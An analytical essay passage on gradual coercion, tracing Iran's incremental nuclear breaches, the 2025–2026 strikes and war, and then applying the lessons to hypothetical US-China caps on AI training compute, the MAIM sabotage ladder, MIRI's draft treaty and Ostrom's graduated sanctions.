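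The Trump administration also saw its pressure as a remedy, because it thought the 2015 deal was too weak and wanted sanctions to produce a stricter one. Brewer and Nephew noted that people abroad were incredulous when American officials insisted that Iran keep to a deal the United States had left. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and criticised the American withdrawal, but they rejected Iran's legal claim when they opened the dispute procedure.

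Iran's claim is more convincing for 2019 than for later years. Slightly exceeding the stockpile limit was a modest reply to the loss of most of its oil exports. Enriching to 60 percent is much harder to defend as a proportionate answer to sanctions, and the IAEA says Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced highly enriched uranium. But by then Iran had a newer grievance, an explosion on 11 April 2021 that damaged its enrichment plant at Natanz and that it blamed on Israel. The IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 60 Percent* (2021) reported the higher enrichment six days later.

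Iran's early steps were small, like those in Schelling's account of salami tactics. But Schelling's prober pretends that a trespass was an accident, whereas Iran announced most of its steps and often wrote to the IAEA beforehand. Other governments therefore had little doubt about what Iran was doing, but they disagreed about whether it had been provoked and where it would stop.

### Lines that inspectors can see

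In June 2019 American officials began to call any cut in Iran's one-year breakout time unacceptable. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb. Brewer and Nephew, in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, criticised this line as soon as it appeared. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but analysts have to calculate breakout time from the size of the stock, its enrichment and the number and type of centrifuges, so they can disagree about whether Iran has crossed the line. By early 2020 most estimates were well below a year, and the United States had not attacked any nuclear site.

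Later warnings were vaguer. In *A Redline for Iran?*, Brewer and Miller quote Robert Malley, President Biden's envoy for Iran, who said in 2021 that Washington would not "sit idly by" if the programme got "too close for comfort". He did not specify a quantity or level of enrichment. China had used nearly the same words about Vietnam, but Zhou Enlai had backed them with specific private warnings.

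The weakness of a precise line is that a rival can stop just short of it and expand in other ways. In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20 percent enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it into material for reactor fuel, but kept installing centrifuges. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on setting a red line.

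The steps that matter most are often the hardest to see. Inspectors can measure how much uranium Iran has enriched, and to what level, as long as they can visit the plants, but a small team can work on a bomb's design in an ordinary office building. After February 2021 the IAEA could no longer check for such work under the deal. It also lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making, so it could not rule out a secret plant. A government could threaten war over bomb design or a secret plant and still not learn in time that Iran had started either one.

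A 2019 commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy proposed drawing the line at inspectors' access instead of at an estimate of breakout time. It argued that a "sneakout" at secret sites was more likely than a dash for bomb material at a known plant, because inspectors could detect the dash within days. Drawing the line at access also has the advantage that Iran could hardly bar inspectors unnoticed.

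But Iran also reduced inspectors' access gradually. On 5 January 2020 it said it would continue to cooperate with the IAEA "as in the past". In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places a country has not declared. An understanding reached that month preserved some monitoring for a while (IAEA, 2021). In June 2022 Iran removed IAEA monitoring cameras. Inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow, so inspections did not end on a single day.

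### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, thought arms-control experts worried too much about catching cheats and too little about how to respond. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. He took up the problem again the next year in an article titled "After Detection—What?"

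Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, explains that Iklé distinguished restorative from punitive responses to violations of an agreement. A restorative response returns the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. This is a weak deterrent because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response leaves the violator worse off, but the injured countries must accept heavier military spending and a more dangerous arms competition. Iklé expected many of them to refuse, especially if it put their other policies at risk. He also had little faith in world opinion as a deterrent, because people forget violations.

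Iran kept breaching the limits because it could tolerate the consequences. Detection was not the main difficulty at its known enrichment plants. The IAEA reported Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and in 2019 the breaches were public within days.

The deal's chief penalty was the return of the old UN sanctions. Any party could complain to the Security Council, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. But this "snapback" was also likely to end the deal, which had no smaller penalties for small breaches. The Europeans did not use the snapback until August 2025, less than two months before the option was due to expire. The Trump administration had tried to use it in August 2020, but most Security Council members said the United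 States could not because it had left the deal.

Washington had also imposed most of its own punishment before Iran broke any limit. When Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, it was already under the American sanctions that were supposed to deter a breach, so it risked little more, short of war. The sanctions of 2018 had partly "killed the hostage", as American officials had feared doing in Vietnam, though Washington could still offer to lift them. Iklé's advice was meant for a case in which one country cheats while the others comply, and it is harder to apply when one of the others has already left the agreement.

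Roberts adds that countries seldom join in punishing a breach that does not threaten them. Russia and China voted against the censures in the table. Roberts also says that American allies had come to distrust American evidence of cheating, but the evidence about Iran's uranium came from international inspectors and often from Iran itself.

### Did slow responses let the programme grow?

In *Blocking the Breakout*, Noronha (2024) wrote that Iran had "crept closer and closer toward breakout" and urged Washington to declare a red line and enforce it. He cited a July 2024 American intelligence report that Iran had put itself in a better position to build a nuclear device if it chose to. JINSA's *Red Lines Can Help Address Iran's Nuclear Escalation*, published early in the Biden years, had called for plans to contain Iran's nuclear programme while diplomats waited for serious talks.

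The growth in Iran's stock of enriched uranium supports them. Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent in January 2021 and 440.9 kg by June 2025. Some of its gains would also be hard to reverse, because its engineers would still know how to build and run better centrifuges even if it diluted its uranium or shipped it abroad. The pauses between Iran's steps gave it time to improve its centrifuges, as well as giving other governments time to negotiate.

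It is less clear that a firmer response short of war would have stopped this. Iran started enriching to 60 percent within a week of the sabotage at Natanz, and it removed cameras or expanded enrichment soon after several censure votes. Advocates of firmness can answer that a censure is only a statement, and that Iran may have prepared these steps in advance and waited for an excuse. The timing fits both accounts, though it suggests that mild penalties provoked Iran without hurting it.

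The case for patience rests on what inspectors could still see. The IAEA reported in May 2025 that its inspectors had verified all the uranium enriched to 60 percent that Fordow had produced since November 2022. They last visited the plant on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Governments could therefore watch the most dangerous part of the known stock grow and had reason to hope for some warning if Iran started to enrich it further.

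Patience also kept a settlement possible, though nobody reached one. Talks to revive the deal broke down in 2022. American and Iranian negotiators met five times in the spring of 2025 and had planned a sixth meeting for 15 June. Nobody can know whether that meeting would have produced anything. Both sides had missed earlier chances, and delay left Iran with a larger stock of enriched uranium to bargain with.

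Slow responses probably let Iran accumulate more uranium than an early attack would have, but they also preserved a fairly good record of where that uranium was. The record of Iran's centrifuges, however, had been incomplete since 2021, so slow responses had already failed to preserve some of the information their defenders wanted to keep.

### The strikes and the return of sanctions

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about its plan for the Isfahan enrichment plant, and the agency arranged to inspect the site on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, and the agency cancelled the visit. The attacks, which the United States joined on 22 June, lasted until 24 June. The IAEA judged from satellite pictures that they had extensively damaged the underground halls at Natanz and probably done very significant damage at Fordow. The attacks also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. The campaign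 was closer to brute force than to coercion, and in twelve days it wrecked much of an enrichment programme that six years of protests, sanctions and censures had failed to contain.

The bombing also ended the inspections that had continued under a more patient approach. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran must declare any transfer of material. By the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation. By early September the agency had not returned to any of the bombed sites and could not say where the enriched uranium was.

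The dispute over sanctions hindered the attempt to restore inspections. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions, on 28 August. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo meant to lead back to full inspections, but UN sanctions returned on the night of 27–28 September, and Iran later called the agreement void. Reuters' *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is Long Overdue, IAEA Report Says* notes that the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by November the agency had gone five months without one.

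Critics of the slow response can argue that an earlier attack would have left less uranium to lose track of. In early 2021, Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 percent to hide. But its programme was also further from a bomb then, and an attack might have led Iran to end inspections four years sooner.

In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it went without verifying Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could not rule out diversion. TRT World reported that the agency was still asking for access after a new war began on 28 February 2026.

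## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time in nine months. In the first 100 hours they struck hundreds of military targets and killed several top leaders, including Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, according to The Intelligencer's *Bridges and infrastructure hit as US struck deeper inside Iran* (2026). In July, after a truce broke down, President Trump tried a more measured approach, promising to destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran shot at a ship.

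The United States opened with a heavy blow and then carried out limited reprisals against the same target. As of 4 December 2026, neither had brought a lasting settlement.

### What the attackers wanted

Ray Takeyh, an Iran specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it hard to say why Trump had started the war, because the administration kept changing its explanation. In *Will Iran Turn Into a Forever War?* (2026), he suggests that two events in January made Trump expect an easy victory. American forces had removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an uprising had shaken the Iranian government before it restored order.

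Trump's demands were extreme. By mid-March he had demanded Iran's "unconditional surrender", insisted on choosing its next leader, and told its armed forces to lay down their arms or die. *Strategic bombing worked only once*, a column by Harlan Ullman (2026), listed these demands and predicted that bombing would not achieve them without ground troops. Ullman was the main author of "shock and awe", the doctrine of stunning an enemy with sudden, overwhelming force, so he was not biased against heavy force. His claim that conventional strategic bombing had never worked is too sweeping, because Milosevic gave in to it over Kosovo, though NATO let him stay in power.

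Some supporters of the attack hoped that killing Iran's leaders would weaken the state enough for the population to overthrow it. Analysts at the Stimson Center found almost no historical support for this idea, because people under bombardment tend to rally even behind a government they hate. Britain stayed out of the strikes, and its prime minister, Keir Starmer, said his government did not believe in "regime change from the skies" (quoted in Smith 2026, *Regime Change from the Sky*).

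*Iran in the Box* (2026), published a month into the war, read its opening more favourably. It argued that Washington and Israel meant to limit what Iran could do after the main fighting ended, rather than bring down the government at once. They sought to do this by destroying missiles, drones, ships and air defences, and by threatening economic assets such as Kharg Island. If that was the plan, the government's survival was not a failure, and the campaign's success depended on how much military power Iran lost.

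### What Iran kept

Iran's political system survived the killings. Takeyh writes that its elite had several layers and kept control, and that the new leadership saw the war as a matter of life and death. By July Khamenei's successor was promising to avenge him, The Straits Times reported in *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026).

Many of Iran's missiles survived too. In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2026) relayed press reports from May of a confidential CIA assessment, which found that Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles after weeks of heavy bombing. Trump had told reporters that perhaps 18 or 19 percent of Iran's missile capability was left. Iran had also reopened nearly all its underground missile stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished assembling new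 ones. It had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

The February attack left Iran little time to adapt before the heaviest strikes. But Iran had done much of its adapting in advance, with mobile launchers and underground stores. Critics of gradualism can fairly answer that the strikes of June 2025 had given it eight months' warning. On that view, the February attack was the second step in a slow sequence, and nobody has yet tested a heavy first blow.

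Iran retaliated against American allies around the Gulf, and an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the deadliest attack on US troops in the war. Iran also disrupted shipping through the strait. Takeyh calls this disruption Iran's indispensable source of leverage because it raised costs for the whole world economy. Neither North Vietnam nor Yugoslavia could do anything comparable.

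*Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that in mid-June the two governments agreed to end the war and reopen the strait, leaving the nuclear programme for later talks. The United States lifted its blockade of Iran on 18 June, and tankers began to move. Trump had settled for far less than the unconditional surrender he had demanded. Much of what he obtained was the return of free passage, which Iran had disrupted only after he attacked.

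The deal lasted barely three weeks. Iran soon resumed its strikes on ships, the two sides bombed each other, and by 12 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over. In talks through Oman, the United States wanted Iran to promise publicly that it would leave ships alone and charge no tolls.

### One bridge or power plant per ship

The American bombing that followed was gradual in the ordinary sense. It began around 12 July with strikes on radars, missile launchers and small boats along the coast, and Trump reimposed the blockade a day later. On 17 July American forces bombed bridges and an airport, and Iran responded by hitting a power and desalination plant in Kuwait, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Renew Conflict With Strikes on Bridge, Desalination Plant* (2026). The raids then moved inland and reached the outskirts of Tehran.

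On 22 July Trump announced that the United States would destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT" each time Iran shot at a ship in the strait. The targets could include some in the capital. *Trump Threatens To Destroy One Bridge or Power Plant in Iran* (DeCamp 2026) reports that an Iranian official threatened to attack infrastructure across the region in return.

This was a fixed tariff of punishment, with the same reprisal for every offence, rather than gradual escalation, in which reprisals get steadily worse. Under a fixed tariff, the target decides how much it will suffer by choosing how often to offend.

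Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gains 8 units from each attack on a ship. If the tariff is 5, the attacker comes out 3 units ahead on every attack. If the tariff is 10, it loses 2 units on even the first. If reprisals instead rise up a ladder of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, it gains from the first three attacks, breaks even on the fourth and loses on the fifth. A ladder can therefore reach a sufficient penalty even if the coercer does not know at the start how large it must be, but the attacker first gains from several attacks and has time to prepare for the higher rungs. A tariff should stop the attacks at once if it is high enough, but may never stop them if it is too low.

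A tariff has one clear merit by Schelling's standards, because the target can see exactly what the punishment is for and how to avoid it. But the coercer also announces the maximum punishment for an attack, and it has to respond every time, since a single unanswered attack casts doubt on the whole scheme. The same punishment can also do more harm as it is repeated, since losing a fifth power station will hurt a country more than losing the first. If the target retaliates for each reprisal, the coercer and its allies suffer as well.

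When Trump announced his tariff of reprisals, American forces had been bombing bridges for at least five days, so Iran would have struggled to tell which bridges it could save by holding its fire. Such a tariff works best when there is no fighting, because the target then has something to lose by starting it.

The penalty was also mild compared with what Iran had already suffered. By late July the Iranian Health Ministry had counted 3,434 deaths since February, 55 of them in the latest round. Trump had reversed Schelling's sequence by killing the supreme leader first and threatening bridges afterwards.

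### What followed the pledge

The Pentagon suspended the bombing late on 24 July, two days after the pledge and after 13 nights of strikes. An Iranian official said that Iran would hold its fire for as long as the Americans did (Hafezi and Satter, 2026, *Iran will halt attacks as long as US maintains pause*). The pledge is unlikely to have brought about this offer, because Iran was offering to match an American pause rather than giving in to a threat.

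Trump had his own reasons to stop. The Irish Times' *US halts Iran attacks for third night* (2026) reported that a senior commander had told him the campaign had reached its "limit of effectiveness" and that Trump had been warned munitions were dwindling. Congressional elections were also coming in November, and the war was unpopular and was raising fuel prices.

The pause did not lead to peace. In late September negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, as MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reported.

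On 4 December 2026, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, and more tankers came under attack. The US military had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels under the blockade. It had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, so Iran had not closed the strait completely. Trump argued that the blockade was strangling Iran's economy and that he needed neither more bombing nor a deal, although he thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes after a new Israeli government took office.

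By then Trump does not seem to have been applying the July policy of a fixed penalty for each attack, since ships were still being attacked and he saw no need to bomb. The policy was also hard to apply because the attacks had become difficult to count and the two sides disagreed about the number. On 3 December Iran claimed that another tanker had hit a mine, one of several such claims that week, CBS News reported. The United States maintained that the strait was free of mines, and independent monitors had trouble checking.

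The blockade in early December resembled George's try-and-see approach more than an ultimatum. Trump said the escorts could continue for as long as necessary, and he was waiting for the pressure to work.

### Vietnam again, or a trap?

Takeyh sees the July campaign as a repeat of Vietnam. He argues that American leaders keep trying to coerce middle-sized powers by gradually increasing the punishment for defiance, and keep underestimating how much the other side can absorb. The opponent adapts and answers each step with one of its own, and the list of targets grows until it includes civilian ones. He expected Iran to respond to further attacks by striking American bases, which would bring more American retaliation. He proposed replacing the bombing with a multinational force, approved by the United Nations, to protect shipping.

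The fighting in July fits this description fairly well. Each side widened its targets in response to the other, and within a week both sides' targets included civilian infrastructure. But the war did not begin gradually, and Takeyh's account of its opening weakens his case against small steps in particular. He says Iran's government held together after the February killings because its leaders were fighting for survival and would endure more than a distant power in a war of choice. That argument applies to a heavy attack as much as to a slow one, and it is close to what the Vietnamese documents suggest about Hanoi.

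Robert Pape's argument applies to both stages of the war. He has warned that attacks like this one begin with precise and successful strikes, fail to produce the intended political result, and tempt the attacker to escalate further, which widens the war and damages the attacker's original aims. In an interview quoted by the Libertarian Institute, he said that in more than a century air power without ground forces had never toppled a government. Bombs may hit their targets, he argued, but they set off "politics in the target government and in the target society that work against us".

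*The Air Power Illusion*, a newsletter essay, describes how bombing gives the security forces more authority, makes dissent more dangerous, and turns people's fear toward the foreign enemy. Governments are more likely to collapse when their armies do, as in Russia during the First World War.

The war partly supports Pape. Killing Khamenei was a striking tactical success, but by the summer the United States was bombing Iran again, over a strait that Iran had not been blocking before the war. The word "trap," however, suggests that an attacker cannot stop, and Trump stopped the July bombing, apparently because it was achieving little and using up scarce weapons. He had more trouble leaving the war, since in December the navy was still running a blockade and protecting tankers. The failed attempts at regime change that Pape lists are also weak evidence about smaller demands. His own *Bombing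 to Win* counts the 1972 bombing of North Vietnam and the 1991 air war against Iraq as successes.

### Whether restraint weakened the threat

Defenders of the February attack argued that force can restore a country's credibility and change what its enemies expect, even without a quick victory. People who favour a firmer line can argue on this basis that the damage came after the attack, when Washington let Iran see where it would stop.

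The critics have some evidence. Trump repeatedly called off military campaigns and then resumed them. By the end of June, Washington's Gulf allies had lost faith in its protection, which helped Iran assert control over the strait, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). Newspapers reported the munitions shortage three days after the bombing stopped, so Iran did not have to guess at American limits.

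Hy Rothstein writes in the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (November 2026) that wealthy democracies worried about casualties see bombing as a low-cost, low-commitment tool. This appeal may weaken the threat, because an opponent who also sees bombing that way has a reason to wait for the attacker to lose interest.

The events of July do not fit the argument from restraint very well, though. Iran stepped up its attacks on ships and Gulf countries as the American bombing got heavier, and offered to stop when the bombing stopped. This looks more like Jervis's spiral than like an aggressor exploiting a mild response. The attacks of early December are better evidence for the hawks, because Iran was attacking tankers when there was no American bombing campaign. But Iran was still under a blockade, and in September its officials had tied reopening the strait to the end of that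 blockade.

The heavy opening may also have caused some of the restraint, since munitions used in the spring were not available in the summer. Joe Funderburke made the related criticism in Small Wars Journal that the United States had used up its coercive leverage before securing any compliance it could verify. Khamenei's death is the clearest example, since it could not be reversed in return for concessions from his successors.

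### Speed, weight and the size of the demand

The February attack was as fast and heavy as airmen had wanted since Rolling Thunder, and it went further than Short had proposed for Belgrade by killing the enemy's leader. Iran still rebuilt much of its missile force and refused to surrender. This refutes the belief that a fast, heavy campaign will reliably fix the faults of a slow one.

The war does not show that fast, heavy bombing is useless. Pfitzner (2026), in *Are You Tired of Winning Yet?*, draws the broad lesson that air power cannot force a favourable peace. Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, calls air power essential but insufficient, a view that fits Kosovo and the Gulf War better.

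The demands made in March were also so large that the war's opening is a poor test. In the invented example of Pape's equation, a target had a 0.6 chance of keeping a prize worth 100 and risked harm worth 80. If a heavy attack makes that harm certain, R is 60 minus 80, or −20, and the target should give in. If the coercer also demands twice as much, so that the prize is worth 200, R becomes 120 minus 80, or 40, and the target should hold out even though it is sure to suffer. Iran's leaders had even more reason to hold out, because the Americans had already killed many of their colleagues and surrender offered little assurance of safety.

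By July the United States was demanding that Iran stop shooting at ships and let them pass through the strait without tolls. Iran would have had to give up its best means of hurting the United States while Washington kept the blockade it had just reimposed, so the demand was larger than it looked. In June, Iran had let tankers through when the United States lifted the blockade in return, though only for a few weeks.

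## Answering slow breaches of AI limits

Iran had accepted exact limits in 2015, so inspectors could say how far it had exceeded them. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had accepted no such limits on AI. Any discussion of how a government should answer a slow breach therefore has to assume a hypothetical agreement.

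### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to set up a dialogue on AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would also open a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November" and concern "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. China's State Council said "in November" and called the subject AI, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), although the White House had said that both sides accepted the new name. The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the two governments may struggle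 to agree on a definition of something like a training run.

Neither statement defined "incident". As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep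 the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They did reach one new understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limits how armies use AI but not how powerful AI may become, and Bessent described no way for either country to check on the other.

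Neither government seems to have published an account of the November round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

No binding limit appears to be in force on how far the United States or China may develop AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, but if it carries them out, it can train as large a model as it likes.

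### A cap that a rival exceeds slowly

Suppose the two countries agree to cap the training of any one model at 10^26 operations. A laboratory in one of them then exceeds the cap by 10 percent, and its government blames a difference in accounting. Each later model uses 10 percent more than the one before. The tenth uses about 2.6 times the permitted amount, though no single increase would have seemed worth a crisis. These are salami tactics like those Iran's critics complained of, except that Iran usually announced its steps.

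An outsider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run, and the share of the top speed that the software achieves. If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), run for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the cap. At 30 percent they perform 0.78 × 10^26, and at 50 percent 1.3 × 10^26. Analysts might learn the number of chips from purchases, buildings and electricity use, but the share depends on software they cannot see. Even if they knew everything else, their estimate could be off by a quarter in either direction, more than the rival's first two steps combined.

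The two governments could also disagree about what to count. Developers usually train a model on a large body of text and then train it further by rewarding good answers. They may use an older model to write some of the training material. A government that left out the later training, or the older model's work, could sincerely believe it had complied. A laboratory could divide a training run among several sites or rent chips in another country. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

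Progress in software raises another problem, because models can improve quickly without any breach of the cap. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run at the cap would after two years match what had once required eight times the cap. A law-abiding laboratory would gain more from this than the cheat gained from ten small breaches. Its rival, seeing such rapid improvement, might well conclude that the laboratory was cheating.

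### The sabotage ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to deal with dangerous AI projects that doesn't require an agreed cap. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a country close to being the only one with superintelligence would threaten every other country, either by dominating them or by losing control of the AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

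Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, to find out what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers might spoil the training so that the finished model performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks, such as on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. If those fail, a government might bomb the data centre, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect this would probably be unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

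"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and finding ways to tell threatening projects from ordinary commercial ones.

The threat to sabotage a project is deterrence by denial, but sabotage itself is closer to brute force. Covert sabotage cannot coerce, because the victim does not know who attacked it or what the attacker wants it to stop doing. The victim may even blame the failure on its own mistake, fix it and carry on. So the plan requires governments to advertise their readiness to sabotage while hiding each act. That is possible, but a victim that doesn't know it has been attacked learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

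Critics have mostly attacked the plan for lacking a clear red line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a project in which AI systems do AI research without people and improve very fast. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), answered that progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, is gradual and hard for outsiders to see. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that chips and data centres may be poor guides to what a laboratory can do, that a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react, and that intensive spying could provoke the escalation it was meant to prevent. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, liked the idea of deterrence better but wanted earlier lines that governments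 could observe more easily.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly sharp lines or perfect intelligence, and that governments can make their lines clearer over time. This is right but incomplete, and Schelling also saw some use in being unpredictable. But a rival that advances in small steps learns from each one that draws no reaction, and after several it has a fairly good idea of which actions don't cross the line.

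A compute cap would answer part of the criticism because both sides would have accepted the line. But the ladder would still suit small breaches poorly. Its lowest step above espionage is sabotage, and no government is likely to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival over an unconfirmed 10 percent excess. It would need a milder first step, such as asking for an explanation or sending inspectors.

### The draft treaty

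MIRI proposed a system with those milder steps in a 2025 draft treaty, published to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so the draft is strict. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the imaginary cap above. It requires countries to gather their AI chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. It also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because they would weaken any fixed cap every year.

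A new international agency would run the system, with a conference of all member countries, a technical staff and an Executive Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar structure. A country that suspected another of a breach would complain to that country and inform the Council. The accused country would have to acknowledge the complaint almost at once and explain itself within days. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the complaining country could take it to the Council and seek an inspection of the suspect site.

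For more serious cases, the draft allows "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. A country may take them when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, even if the offender never joined the treaty. These actions are supposed to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, countries should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

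A country that takes a protective action has to announce what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop when the danger is over. The Council reviews the action afterwards. These rules follow Schelling's advice closely, since the target can see how the attack relates to the offence and knows how to bring the attack to an end. The target also has to do much less under these rules than the United States asked of Iran in March 2026.

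The short deadlines make sense for AI because a 100-day training run could easily finish during a dispute as slow as the one over Iran's enrichment. But a few days may be too short for an honest government that has to question a private company, review the company's records and protect its own military secrets.

The rules on force look weaker. Members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. But a government whose data centre has been attacked will probably not agree that the attack was proper, and it will have to decide how to respond before the Council finishes its review. The emergency exception is also wide, because the country that wants to attack judges for itself whether it has time for sanctions. People who share MIRI's fears would tend to think it doesn't.

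### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, irrigation water and fisheries, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she looked for features shared by the lasting arrangements. One was graduated sanctions, meaning that rule-breakers were likely to receive penalties that depended on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence. First offenders often paid very little.

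In one of Ostrom's Japanese examples, taken from Margaret McKean's work, villagers entered the common forest before the official opening day because they needed poles for their vegetables. The guards caught them, but the village recognised their need and settled for a donation to the local school. Ostrom thought a heavy fine on someone who had broken a rule in an emergency might cause resentment and make him less willing to obey in future. A small fine reminded him that others were watching and reassured everyone else that they were not fools to keep the rules, since people mostly obeyed on condition that their neighbours did.

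This gives a reason for small first steps that is missing from the arguments over Vietnam. The village's small penalty showed that the guards had noticed, and it left the offender a member in good standing, rather than hinting at terrible things to come. The penalties could still grow if he offended again, unlike Trump's fixed penalty of one bridge or power plant per ship.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of how communities manage natural resources and found good support for Ostrom's principles, though they suggested revising some of them. These findings do not prove that graduated sanctions make a community last, because villages where people already trust one another may find it easier to be lenient.

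The finding carries over to two great powers only in part. Ostrom chose small cases, each within a single country and involving between 50 and 15,000 people. A villager could not threaten the whole village for fining him, but China and the United States could each do enormous damage to the other. With only two parties, the accuser would also be the judge unless both accepted an outside body. Ostrom's villagers could usually see their neighbours' cows or irrigation gates while doing their own work, whereas China and the United States would have to make a separate effort to monitor each other's data centres.

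A single offence can also do more lasting harm. A farmer who takes too much water harms his neighbours for a season, but a laboratory that builds a dangerous model may do harm that nobody can reverse. Graduated sanctions therefore suit breaches that are small, possibly accidental and well below the dangerous level. If the cap is set just below the level at which a model becomes catastrophic, the first offence may leave nobody able to impose stronger sanctions for a second.

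That is an argument for setting the cap low. If the cap were well below the point of danger, governments could treat a 10 percent excess much as the village treated the early pole-cutters. MIRI's low limit would provide some margin if the danger lies far above it, but MIRI admits it is not very confident about where the danger begins, and a low limit would also forbid many useful models.

### What a rival could do between steps

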